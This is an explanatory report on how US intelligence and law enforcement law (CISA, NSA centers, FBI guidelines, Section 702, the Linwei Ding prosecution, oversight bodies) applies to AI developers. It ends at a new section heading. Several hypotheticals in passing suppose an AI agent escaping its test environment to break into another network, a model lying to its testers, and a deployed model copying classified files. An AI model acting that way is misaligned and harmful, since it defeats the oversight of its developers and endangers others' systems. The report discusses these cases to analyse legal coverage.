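Companies that discovered a break-in often hesitated to share the details because their lawyers worried about privacy and antitrust suits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed this by letting companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government despite other laws. An indicator might be the address of an attacker's server or a description of how the attacker got past a security control. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

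Congress kept the NSA from becoming companies' main point of contact. To get protection from lawsuits, a company generally has to send its information through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security. The president may choose another agency to run a similar system, but the law expressly rules out the Defense Department and the NSA. Homeland Security passes what it receives to several departments, including Defense, so the NSA can still see it. A developer may send indicators straight to the NSA, but normally without the same protection. Officials may not use the law to demand information or make a federal contract depend on a company sharing it.

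Unlike the definition of counterintelligence, this law's definition of a threat requires no foreign link. It covers an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. If an AI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's network, the developer could probably share the technical details under the law, even if no person had told the agent to do it. A model that only lied to its testers would probably not qualify, because lying does not by itself endanger a computer system.

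The law was due to expire on September 30, 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November. Early in 2026, Congress extended it again, but only to September 30 of that year. A developer that wants to rely on the law now would need to check that a later extension applies. Information that companies shared while the law was in force stays protected even if the law has lapsed.

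### The two centers that deal with companies

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020, mainly to help defense contractors. A company qualifies for its free, voluntary services if it has a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information. The services include scans for weaknesses in a company's internet-facing systems, a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites, and warnings drawn from the NSA's intelligence. OpenAI and Google have both had Pentagon contracts, so they would probably qualify while they do such work.

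The 1990 directive supports part of this work, since some contractors run national security systems. Many others hold only unclassified defense information, so the center needs a different legal basis to work with them. The Defense Department has separate authority to run a security program for its contractors, and each company agrees to take part. This consent matters because some of the services involve examining data about the company's network.

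General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023 and placed it inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The new center's staff study how attackers might steal or manipulate AI systems and publish advice on preventing it. The NSA can most easily justify hands-on help for defense contractors and operators of national security systems. To give such help to any other developer, it would need another reason, such as a threat to a product the government uses, a request from another agency with authority to help, or a presidential order.

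The NSA has defined AI security as protecting AI systems from learning, doing or revealing the wrong thing. Read literally, "doing the wrong thing" includes misalignment. But a broad definition does not expand an agency's legal authority, and Nakasone presented the center mainly as a response to foreign threats.

### How the division applies to an AI developer

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own computers in Texas, then installs a copy on a classified Pentagon network. That network is a national security system, so the NSA can approve its security standards and warn the Pentagon if the model would endanger the network.

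It is less clear how far this covers a model that causes trouble without any foreign involvement. Under the 1990 directive, the director examines these systems for weakness to "foreign interception and exploitation". But a separate clause, which does not mention foreigners, has the director report on "threats to and vulnerabilities of" the systems. If the installed model began copying classified files to places where they did not belong, that would be a vulnerability whatever the cause. The NSA therefore has a better legal argument for investigating misalignment in these systems under the directive than under the definitions of foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

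The computers in Texas contain the same weights, but they are not a national security system as long as they hold no classified information and serve no military or intelligence mission directly. The National Manager's authority does not let the NSA inspect them, read the training logs or set security rules for them. If the agency found a fault in the Pentagon's copy, it could tell the developer and hope for a repair. The Pentagon, as a customer, could go further and refuse to buy the model unless the developer explained how it was trained.

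The 1987 Act does not forbid the NSA from working with a private developer that agrees. It determined who sets standards for the government's computers and left private owners to set their own. A president can therefore include the NSA in voluntary testing of private models, as the June 2026 order does, without contradicting the Act. Putting the NSA in charge of security standards for the Education Department's chatbots would require a new statute, because Congress has given that job to the Commerce Department.

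Like the NSA, NIST cannot impose security rules on the computers in Texas. Its standards can bind federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them, but they are voluntary for other companies. If the Commerce Department required civilian agencies to use only models that had passed a certain test, developers would have a strong commercial reason to submit their models for testing. The NSA could advise on the test's design, but the Commerce Department would decide whether to accept the advice.

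## 2001 to 2008: the FBI's domestic counterintelligence powers

Unlike the NSA and NIST, the FBI can search an AI developer's offices over the developer's objection if a judge signs a warrant. FBI agents can also make arrests, and federal prosecutors can get them grand jury subpoenas for a company's records. The FBI has the leading role in domestic counterintelligence, which includes finding foreign spies inside the country. A few other members of the intelligence community, such as the Coast Guard, have police powers, but none of them has that role.

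Britain's domestic security service, MI5, investigates spies but has to ask the police to arrest them. Some Americans wanted a similar service after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Congress and President Bush kept domestic intelligence in the FBI and gave the bureau more power.

The Patriot Act, which became law in October 2001, made it easier for the FBI's criminal and intelligence work to support each other. It loosened FISA's purpose test and let prosecutors share foreign intelligence and counterintelligence from grand jury investigations with intelligence officials. If a grand jury subpoenas an AI lab's access logs in a theft case, prosecutors can now share the parts relevant to a foreign spy with the CIA or the NSA, although neither agency could have subpoenaed them.

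### The three levels of inquiry

The Attorney General sets the FBI's working rules. In 2008 Michael Mukasey, then Attorney General, replaced several sets of rules with one, the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, which took effect on December 1 and appears still to be in force. Under the old rules, the methods an agent could use depended on whether the matter counted as crime or national security. For example, an agent checking an early lead could follow a suspected drug dealer but not a suspected spy. Caproni (2008), then the FBI's general counsel, told the Senate in *Attorney General Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* that the new rules would be more uniform and would help turn the bureau into a domestic intelligence agency.

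The guidelines cover federal crimes, foreign intelligence and "threats to the national security". That last term includes international terrorism, hacking by foreigners, and spying or sabotage for foreign powers, organizations or persons. The Attorney General can add other matters consistent with Executive Order 12333, a condition that probably excludes a danger with no foreign link.

Agents can work at three levels, each with its own predicate (the facts they need before they start):

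| | Assessment | Preliminary investigation | Full investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicate | An authorized purpose, but no evidence of wrongdoing | Information or an allegation that a crime or threat may exist | Specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat |
| Example at an AI lab | Foreign spies would probably want the lab's new model | An anonymous caller says an engineer is copying weights | Access logs show that the engineer copied them |
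| Methods | Interviews, public sources, government records, informants, watching people in public, subpoenas for phone and email subscriber details | All of these, plus undercover operations, national security letters, wider subpoenas and court-approved recording of whom someone contacts | All lawful methods, including wiretaps and searches that need a court's approval |
| Time limit | None fixed, but supervisors review it | Six months, which the FBI can extend | None fixed |

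If an FBI agent thinks an AI lab's model weights would attract a foreign intelligence service, she may open an assessment to find out whether one is trying to get them, even if she has no reason to suspect anyone at the lab. She can interview researchers, watch who meets them outside the office, and recruit one of them to report on approaches from foreigners. She can't force the lab to answer questions or hand over its training logs.

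Like the CIA's procedures, the guidelines forbid agents to collect information on US persons solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. The FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide* (2008), the bureau's manual for applying the guidelines, also forbids an inquiry based only on a person's ethnicity. An agent could not open an assessment of every Chinese-born engineer at the lab, though she might lawfully look at everyone with access to the weights.

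Critics thought the assessment stage removed the main protection against abuses like those of the COINTELPRO years. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, contrasts it with older rules that required agents to have "specific and articulable facts" pointing to crime. The objection to assessments is fair, because the FBI can have an informant report on an innocent person before anyone has made an allegation. It applies less to the system as a whole, because agents still need facts to open a full investigation and a judge's approval to tap a phone.

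The guidelines also let the FBI open an investigation because an organization may be the target of infiltration, recruitment or theft, even if it is not a suspect itself. This is the most natural basis for an FBI inquiry at an AI lab, and the inquiry can begin before anything is stolen.

Finally, the FBI may open a full investigation solely to collect foreign intelligence that the government has formally requested, even if no crime or threat is suspected. In these investigations, agents must deal with US persons openly and with their consent as far as practicable. If officials wanted to know how a Chinese developer had obtained its chips, agents would normally have to ask an American lab what it knew and accept a refusal.

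### National security letters

A national security letter is a written demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. Before 2001, the FBI generally needed specific facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act required only that the FBI certify that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying, and it let the heads of field offices sign the certification. Agents cannot use the letters in an assessment.

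Only certain businesses have to answer, and only with certain records:

| Recipient | What the FBI can get |
| --- | --- |
| Phone, email and other communication providers | A customer's name, address, length of service, and billing-type records of contacts |
| Banks and other financial institutions | A customer's financial records |
| Credit bureaus | Identifying details and the names of a person's banks; full credit reports in terrorism cases |

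Another statute covers financial, credit and travel records of government employees with access to classified information, in limited circumstances.

An AI developer's training logs, safety tests and personnel files are not on this list. If the FBI suspects an engineer of selling model weights, it is more likely to send letters to the engineer's bank and phone company than to the lab. The bank's records could then support an application for a FISA order.

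Developers might still receive letters about their users. The letter statute covers Google because it runs Gmail. A company that only offers a chatbot has a better argument for refusing than it would have under Section 702, because the letter statute covers communication services and does not mention companies that store or process data. The broader wording that Congress added in 2024 applies to FISA, not to these letters. As with Section 702, the company's argument fails if its app lets users message each other. Even then, the FBI could learn who held an account but not what the person typed or how the model replied, because the letters do not cover the contents of communications.

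The FBI can attach a secrecy order to a demand if a senior official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomatic relations. The recipient may still tell its lawyers and the employees it needs in order to comply. The recipient can ask a federal court to cancel or change a demand that is unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. If it objects to the secrecy, it can notify the FBI, which has 30 days to ask a court to enforce the order. A judge who finds good reason to believe that disclosure could cause one of those harms must enforce it. A federal appeals court in California upheld this system in 2017. The FBI also reviews secrecy orders after three years and when the investigation closes, but an order can remain in force after both reviews.

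Companies may publish how many national security letters they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499 in six months. Google has done this for years, and has released the text of some letters after the FBI lifted the secrecy requirement. Its totals cover all its services, so readers can't tell how many letters, if any, concerned its chatbot, Gemini. The ranges are even less informative for a smaller AI company, which would publish the same range whether it received 20 letters or none.

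### Linwei Ding, from first suspicion to sentence

The best-documented FBI case at an AI developer concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecution's account.

In May 2022 Ding began copying confidential files into the notes application on a company laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google's monitoring system from detecting the copying immediately. Three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding continued uploading until May 2023, taking more than 1,000 files in total. By the end of that month he had founded a second Chinese company, Zhisuan. According to a document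 he circulated there, "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told a company investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads or about Zhisuan. Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and then resigned.

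On December 29 Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when he was abroad. Google collected Ding's laptop on January 4. FBI agents searched his home with a warrant on January 6, the day before the flight, and obtained the contents of his accounts with a second warrant a week later. The guidelines allow such searches only in a full investigation, so the FBI must have opened one by January 6.

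Google had done most of the investigating before the FBI's search. The FBI's powers mattered because Google could not enter the engineer's home or seize his personal devices. But those powers were of little use during the year in which Google's systems failed to detect the copying.

Agents arrested Ding in March 2024. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* lists four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors raised the number of trade secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Each economic espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for trade secret theft. Unlike ordinary trade secret theft, economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

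Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria refused because the statute does not require sponsorship. But Law360's *USA v. Ding* quotes him in April 2025 as saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but that conviction lasted less than seven months.

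Prosecutors had evidence from autumn 2023 that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies, including an application to a government talent program, but they had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors later argued that Ding had planned the partnership from the start, and that downloading the files to a personal laptop in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

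On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, take the ruling as a sign that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of economic espionage.

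On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 364 days in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

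In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The government can impose sanctions without persuading a jury of anyone's intent.

The acquittal makes the heavier charge harder to use against AI start-ups. Many Chinese founders will eventually seek money or business from the state, and prosecutors must now expect judges to ask whether a founder already intended to do so when copying the files. The FBI can still open a counterintelligence investigation when the files are copied, because its guidelines cover spying for foreign "organizations, or persons" as well as governments.

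### What the FBI does for AI developers

The FBI says little publicly about its work with particular AI labs. Each field office has staff who brief local companies on foreign spying, and the bureau publishes advice on spotting employees who may be stealing secrets. The guidelines let agents share what they know with a private company to prevent a crime or protect the company's property. For instance, agents could warn a lab that a foreign service had approached one of its engineers, although they might not do so if the warning would alert the suspect.

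It is less clear how much the FBI can do when a rival copies a model without stealing any files. In "distillation", a company sends a competitor's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in early 2026. Prosecutors would find it hard to argue that answers a company sells to any customer are trade secrets. They would probably do better with a fraud charge if the rival had used false identities to open accounts. They would still struggle to arrest anyone in China, so the FBI might help most by telling one lab which accounts had attacked another.

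Congress may give more of this work to the NSA. A Senate bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA's AI Security Center shares threat information with frontier developers. Developers would still call the FBI about a suspected employee.

### The dispute over who leads counterintelligence

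In 2025 Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee proposed a National Counterintelligence Center with authority over the FBI's counterintelligence work. Title III of the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* would have put the center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where it would have replaced a weaker coordinating body, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. According to a summary by Modern Action, a website that helps people lobby Congress, the center could have directed or approved counterintelligence activities across the agencies, seen all their counterintelligence information and moved money between them.

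Supporters said that nobody was in charge of the existing system. In the House Intelligence Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2025), David Turner, a former Army intelligence officer, describes it as fragmented and reactive, with several agencies doing overlapping work and no single commander. This could hurt an AI lab if, for example, the NSA intercepted a message about a source in San Francisco, the CIA heard of a new buyer in Shanghai, and the FBI had an unexplained complaint from the lab's security team. A center with access to all three could connect them sooner.

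The FBI wrote to Congress in October 2025 that it "strongly" opposed the plan, according to Political Wire's *FBI Opposes Gabbard Role in Counterintelligence* (2025). The letter was unsigned, but Firstpost reported that FBI director Kash Patel was leading the resistance. *FBI slams House proposal to grant Tulsi Gabbard leading role on counterintelligence* quotes the bureau's main legal objection, that the bill let the center approve "activities" without defining the term. FBI officials asked whether a spy prosecution would need the center's approval, and whether the center's director would gain authority over the Attorney General in every counterintelligence investigation.

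The objection had some merit. Counterintelligence cases often become criminal cases, as a theft at a lab easily could, and the Attorney General is responsible for those. An extra approval could also delay urgent searches. In the Ding case, agents searched the house one day before the suspect was due to leave the country. But the bill's supporters could have met much of the objection by exempting prosecutions and urgent searches, and the FBI's letter did not make fragmentation less of a problem.

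The FBI prevailed that time. The Senate's version left counterintelligence responsibilities unchanged, and the final act seems to have omitted the center. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025), the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford of Arkansas, welcomed a provision on FBI investigations of political candidates and said "We aren't done," but did not mention the center.

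In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved Crawford's next bill, which was more modest. It was meant to make "iterative progress" on counterintelligence and to track the FBI's spending on it more closely. It would also strengthen the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which Crawford had wanted to replace.

The Senate committee took the opposite approach the following month. Section 308 of its bill would extend the CIA's 1947 ban on police powers and internal security functions to the Director of National Intelligence. Under the bill, the director could still help agencies share warnings about AI labs but could not run an investigation inside one.

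## 2001 to 2026: how well the limits have held

On October 4, 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to wiretap inside the United States without the court orders that FISA required. The agency could intercept a call or email if one end was abroad and its analysts suspected that a participant had ties to al-Qaeda. It also collected records of who contacted whom for very large numbers of Americans. The program, code-named Stellar Wind, was the hardest test yet of the rules that followed the Church Committee's investigation, and it continued for several years despite them.

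### The program that bypassed FISA

John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, supplied the legal argument that Congress could not limit the president's power to gather intelligence on a wartime enemy. The office's opinions normally bind the executive branch.

Few people had a chance to disagree. The White House did not let even the NSA's general counsel read the opinion, and the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court it told about the program. It briefed a handful of members of Congress, who could not discuss the program with their staff. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the program without legal or technical advice.

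Officials inside the Justice Department had more effect. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, decided that part of the program lacked an adequate legal basis. In March 2004 James Comey, acting for the hospitalized attorney general, refused to sign the renewal. Bush renewed the program without him, but agreed to change it when Comey and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. The NSA stopped collecting email records in bulk until the surveillance court approved a version of the collection in July. The wiretaps continued, and the public learned of them only when The New York Times reported them in December 2005.

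Congress responded mainly by making much of the surveillance legal, first through a temporary law in 2007 and then through Section 702 in 2008. The 2008 act also protected phone companies from customers' lawsuits over the help they had given after September 11.

No appeals court decided whether the NSA's wiretapping program had been lawful. In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled against the program, but an appeals court threw the case out because the journalists and lawyers who had sued could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, had better evidence because the government had accidentally sent it a classified document about the charity's calls. A judge found in 2010 that the government had wiretapped the charity illegally. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2012, holding that Congress had not allowed this kind of damages claim against the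 government itself.

Several phone companies cooperated after officials assured them that the president had authorized the program. They escaped liability only because Congress changed the law years later. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest had refused to hand over call records without a court order. An AI developer that received a similar request today would have to decide whether to trust the official's assurance, probably without seeing the legal opinion behind it.

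### FBI searches for Americans

The databases built under Section 702 contain Americans' messages to foreign targets. An FBI agent can search the bureau's part of this material for an American's name or email address without a warrant. That part covers only targets relevant to the bureau's full national security investigations. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) puts these at about 3% of all targets in 2025, which would be roughly 10,600.

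Surveillance court opinions that the government released in 2023 describe serious misuse. FBI staff had run searches on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder, and suspects in the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The court found that many of these searches had no adequate link to foreign intelligence.

The FBI's published totals have fallen enormously since then:

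| Year ending in November | Every search counted | Each search term counted once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | About 3 million |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Not published | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Not published | 5,518 |
| 2025 | Not published | 7,413 |

The change in method explains only a small part of the fall. Under the newer method, the FBI counts an email address once even if ten agents search for it. The 2021 total was also unusually high because the FBI checked about 1.9 million terms connected with possible victims of a foreign hacking campaign.

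Much of the decline came before Congress acted. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The 2024 act made several of these changes permanent and added others. Agents now need a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for a US person. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. Agents may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence.

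Supporters of the program see the figures as proof that the reforms worked. The government's summary, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, highlights a 94% drop between 2022 and 2025. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, says the Justice Department's inspector general and staff at a federal privacy board have wondered whether the FBI is now too cautious.

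Critics reply that the FBI left some searches out of its count. One of its systems let an agent select a foreign target's phone number, see a list of everyone in contact with it, and pick one person to read their messages. The FBI did not record these selections as searches. Justice Department lawyers became concerned about them around August 2024, and the inspector general described the problem in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told CyberScoop that the selections clearly met the legal definition of a search. Gerstell thought most would have complied with the rules anyway, but conceded that nobody had the data to show it. The surveillance court's unpublished March 2026 ruling reportedly requires agencies to count these selections, and the administration planned to appeal.

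The totals can also be too high. If an agent runs 50 searches as one batch and only one concerns a US person, the FBI counts all 50. The totals cover only the FBI. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported 7,724 US person search terms in 2025, about twice as many as in 2023 and slightly more than the FBI reported.

FBI searches probably did fall, since the uncounted selections would have to number in the tens of thousands to offset the drop. But the figures cannot show how many improper searches remain.

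American AI developers are US persons, so these rules protect them too. If the FBI heard that Chinese hackers were after a lab's model weights, an agent could search the data for the lab's name to learn whether the hackers had got in. The agent could not run the same search to find out whether the lab's new model had been deceiving testers, unless the agent had specific reasons to expect foreign intelligence in the results.

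### Presidents and their own orders

Executive Order 12333 gives private parties no right to sue, so the executive branch has to enforce it against itself. That may do little to restrain a president who wants to depart from the order. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, read out passages he had persuaded the government to declassify from Office of Legal Counsel opinions. One held that a president need not issue a new order before departing from an old one: "Rather than violate an executive order, the President has instead modified or waived it."

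A reasonable argument for this view is that a president who can repeal an order can presumably also make exceptions to it. Whitehouse objected to the secrecy, because the public and most of Congress would go on reading a published order that no longer described what the agencies were doing.

Whitehouse was worried about Americans abroad. The order protected them from wiretapping, but FISA did not. Congress gave them statutory protection in 2008. The government now needs an individual court order, based on probable cause, to target an American overseas if the same surveillance would require a warrant inside the United States.

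Congress has not done the same for the order's most useful protection for AI developers, the rule against collecting foreign intelligence to learn about Americans' domestic activities. Under the 2007 reasoning, a president could waive that rule for a single lab in a classified memorandum. The waiver could not lift the 1947 ban on CIA internal security functions or authorize a wiretap that FISA forbids, though Yoo's opinion shows that an administration may also claim the power to override a statute.

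Presidents can also drop such rules openly. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum and a framework on how national security agencies should use AI. President Trump rescinded both on June 5, 2026, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The replacement tells agencies to respect civil liberties but leaves the detailed safeguards for a later document.

### Standing to sue

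A person who sues in federal court must have "standing", which requires a concrete injury. That is hard to show when the injury is secret surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke with foreigners whom the NSA was likely to target. Some of the plaintiffs had started flying abroad to meet clients in person.

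The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs could only guess that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own among them. The travel costs did not give them standing, because people cannot create it by spending money to avoid a harm they merely fear.

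The majority pointed out that others could still challenge the law, including criminal defendants whom the government told about the surveillance. It later emerged that the Justice Department had not been telling defendants when its evidence derived from Section 702. The department changed that practice later in 2013, but notices remain rare. ODNI counts two criminal proceedings in 2024 and six in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it intended to use certain FISA information. In one older case, a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for a defendant's communications, but still allowed the evidence.

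A leak can give plaintiffs the proof that they were surveilled. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed a court order that required part of Verizon to hand over all its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could show that the NSA had its records. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize this bulk collection, which the surveillance court had been approving since 2006.

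AI may make this even harder. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee that agencies' use of commercial models adds company secrecy to government secrecy. That combined secrecy may hide the training data and the system's errors from plaintiffs and independent auditors.

### The watchdogs in 2025 and 2026

If hardly anyone can sue, more depends on the bodies that can see classified files. One of them, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reviews counterterrorism programs and advises the president and Congress. The 9/11 Commission recommended such a board because the government was acquiring new powers (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump fired the three Democrats, leaving one Republican, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing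 of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

Two of the three fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ordered their return in May 2025. He wrote that an unlimited power to fire members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his ruling six weeks later, pointing out in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress never wrote a limit on firing into the board's statute.

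The appeals court then put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies without restriction (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). The board's case appears to be still undecided, since *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court in mid-November to protect the board. LeBlanc and Felten can argue that a purely advisory body differs from a regulator, but their chances look poor.

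Even a court victory might not restore the board's quorum of three. Felten's eligibility to serve ended no later than January 2026, according to the court order reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Unless the president appointed others, the board would have only two members, LeBlanc and the remaining Republican.

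In September 2025 the board published a review finding that agencies had updated their privacy procedures as a 2022 executive order required, and its staff have reported on FBI searches. But without a quorum, the board cannot do all of its oversight work. LeBlanc told Just Security that an agreement allowing companies to move Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board. American chatbot companies with European customers therefore have a commercial reason to want it working.

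Trump also fired about 17 inspectors general, the internal investigators of federal departments, on one night in January 2025. They included Robert Storch at the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Congress had required 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings broke the law but declined to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and fire them again. The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those fired, and that office later reported the FBI's uncounted searches.

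The FBI has reduced its own checks. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the bureau's director, Kash Patel, had closed the office that audited compliance with surveillance rules and moved its work to the Inspection Division.

The congressional intelligence committees can still question officials in closed session, cut budgets and let surveillance powers expire, as Congress did with Section 702 in June. The 2024 act also gave certain members access to the surveillance court's proceedings. But members who learn of a problem usually cannot describe it publicly. One senator has been able to say only that the March ruling "found major compliance problems" (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). ODNI agreed in October to handle EPIC's request for the ruling quickly, then ignored two emails about its progress. When Democrats take over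 both chambers in January, they will choose the committees' chairs and can press harder for such documents.

### What internal compliance catches

Defenders of the agencies argue that the public hears about violations largely because the agencies find and report them. ODNI says the government reports every identified Section 702 violation to the surveillance court and Congress. The court can order agencies to delete data or retrain staff, and it sometimes refuses requests. In February 2025 it rejected a proposed program to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not clearly limit the information the agencies could keep about Americans to what was "necessary" for foreign intelligence. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved the new versions in April.

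The FBI audits its own searches for compliance with the rules. An internal audit in 2023 found that 96% of the searches it sampled complied, up from 82% before the bureau's changes.

But nobody can calculate what share of violations the agencies identify, because nobody has a count of the ones they miss. Auditors who work from a log of searches will not notice a search that the software failed to log, which is how the FBI's contact lists escaped attention. The government eventually found that problem itself, as it had an earlier one at the NSA. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the surveillance court that the NSA had been checking new phone records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard. The NSA had been describing the list incorrectly to the court since 2006.

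Internal compliance is weakest when the order comes from the top. An auditor compares what an analyst did with what the rules allow, so Stellar Wind would have passed an audit that treated Yoo's opinion as the rule. Goldsmith and Comey forced a change because they had the rank to challenge that opinion and were willing to resign, but their successors may not be willing to do the same.

Suppose a developer gives the NSA a copy of an unreleased model under an agreement that allows only security testing. If an analyst used it to draft reports on a foreign army, a routine check of the access records would probably reveal the breach. But if the NSA's director approved that use because a lawyer advised that the agreement permitted it, the records would show an authorized user doing authorized work, and the developer would probably never find out.

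### What an AI company could enforce in court

A developer's legal position is strongest when the government makes a demand, because the company knows about the demand and can easily show standing. Its position is much weaker against secret collection.

| Limit | Could a developer enforce it? |
| --- | --- |
| Fourth Amendment | Yes, against a search or demand it knows about |
| Rules on Section 702 directives | Yes, by challenging the directive in the surveillance court |
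| Rules on national security letters | Yes, in an ordinary federal court |
| FISA's ban on unauthorized wiretaps | Only with proof of the wiretap, and probably only against individual officials |
| The 1947 ban on CIA internal security functions | Uncertain |
| Executive Order 12333 and agency procedures | No |

Companies use these rights, and one defeated a Section 702 directive in 2022. Developers are also willing to sue national security agencies, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon excluded it from defense contracts.

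The 1947 ban is harder to enforce because the National Security Act does not mention private lawsuits. A developer that caught the CIA investigating its staff could ask a judge to rule that the agency had exceeded its statutory powers. The developer would have to identify a specific decision to challenge, and the government could answer that the evidence was a state secret. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that FISA does not eliminate that defense in surveillance cases.

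A developer that works with an agency voluntarily may get more protection from its contract than from any of these laws. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and a company can seek compensation if the government discloses them after formally guaranteeing confidentiality. But both sides should be able to acknowledge the contract, because since 1875 the Court has refused to let anyone sue over a secret contract to spy for the United States.

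## 2023 to 2026: which agency tests unreleased AI models

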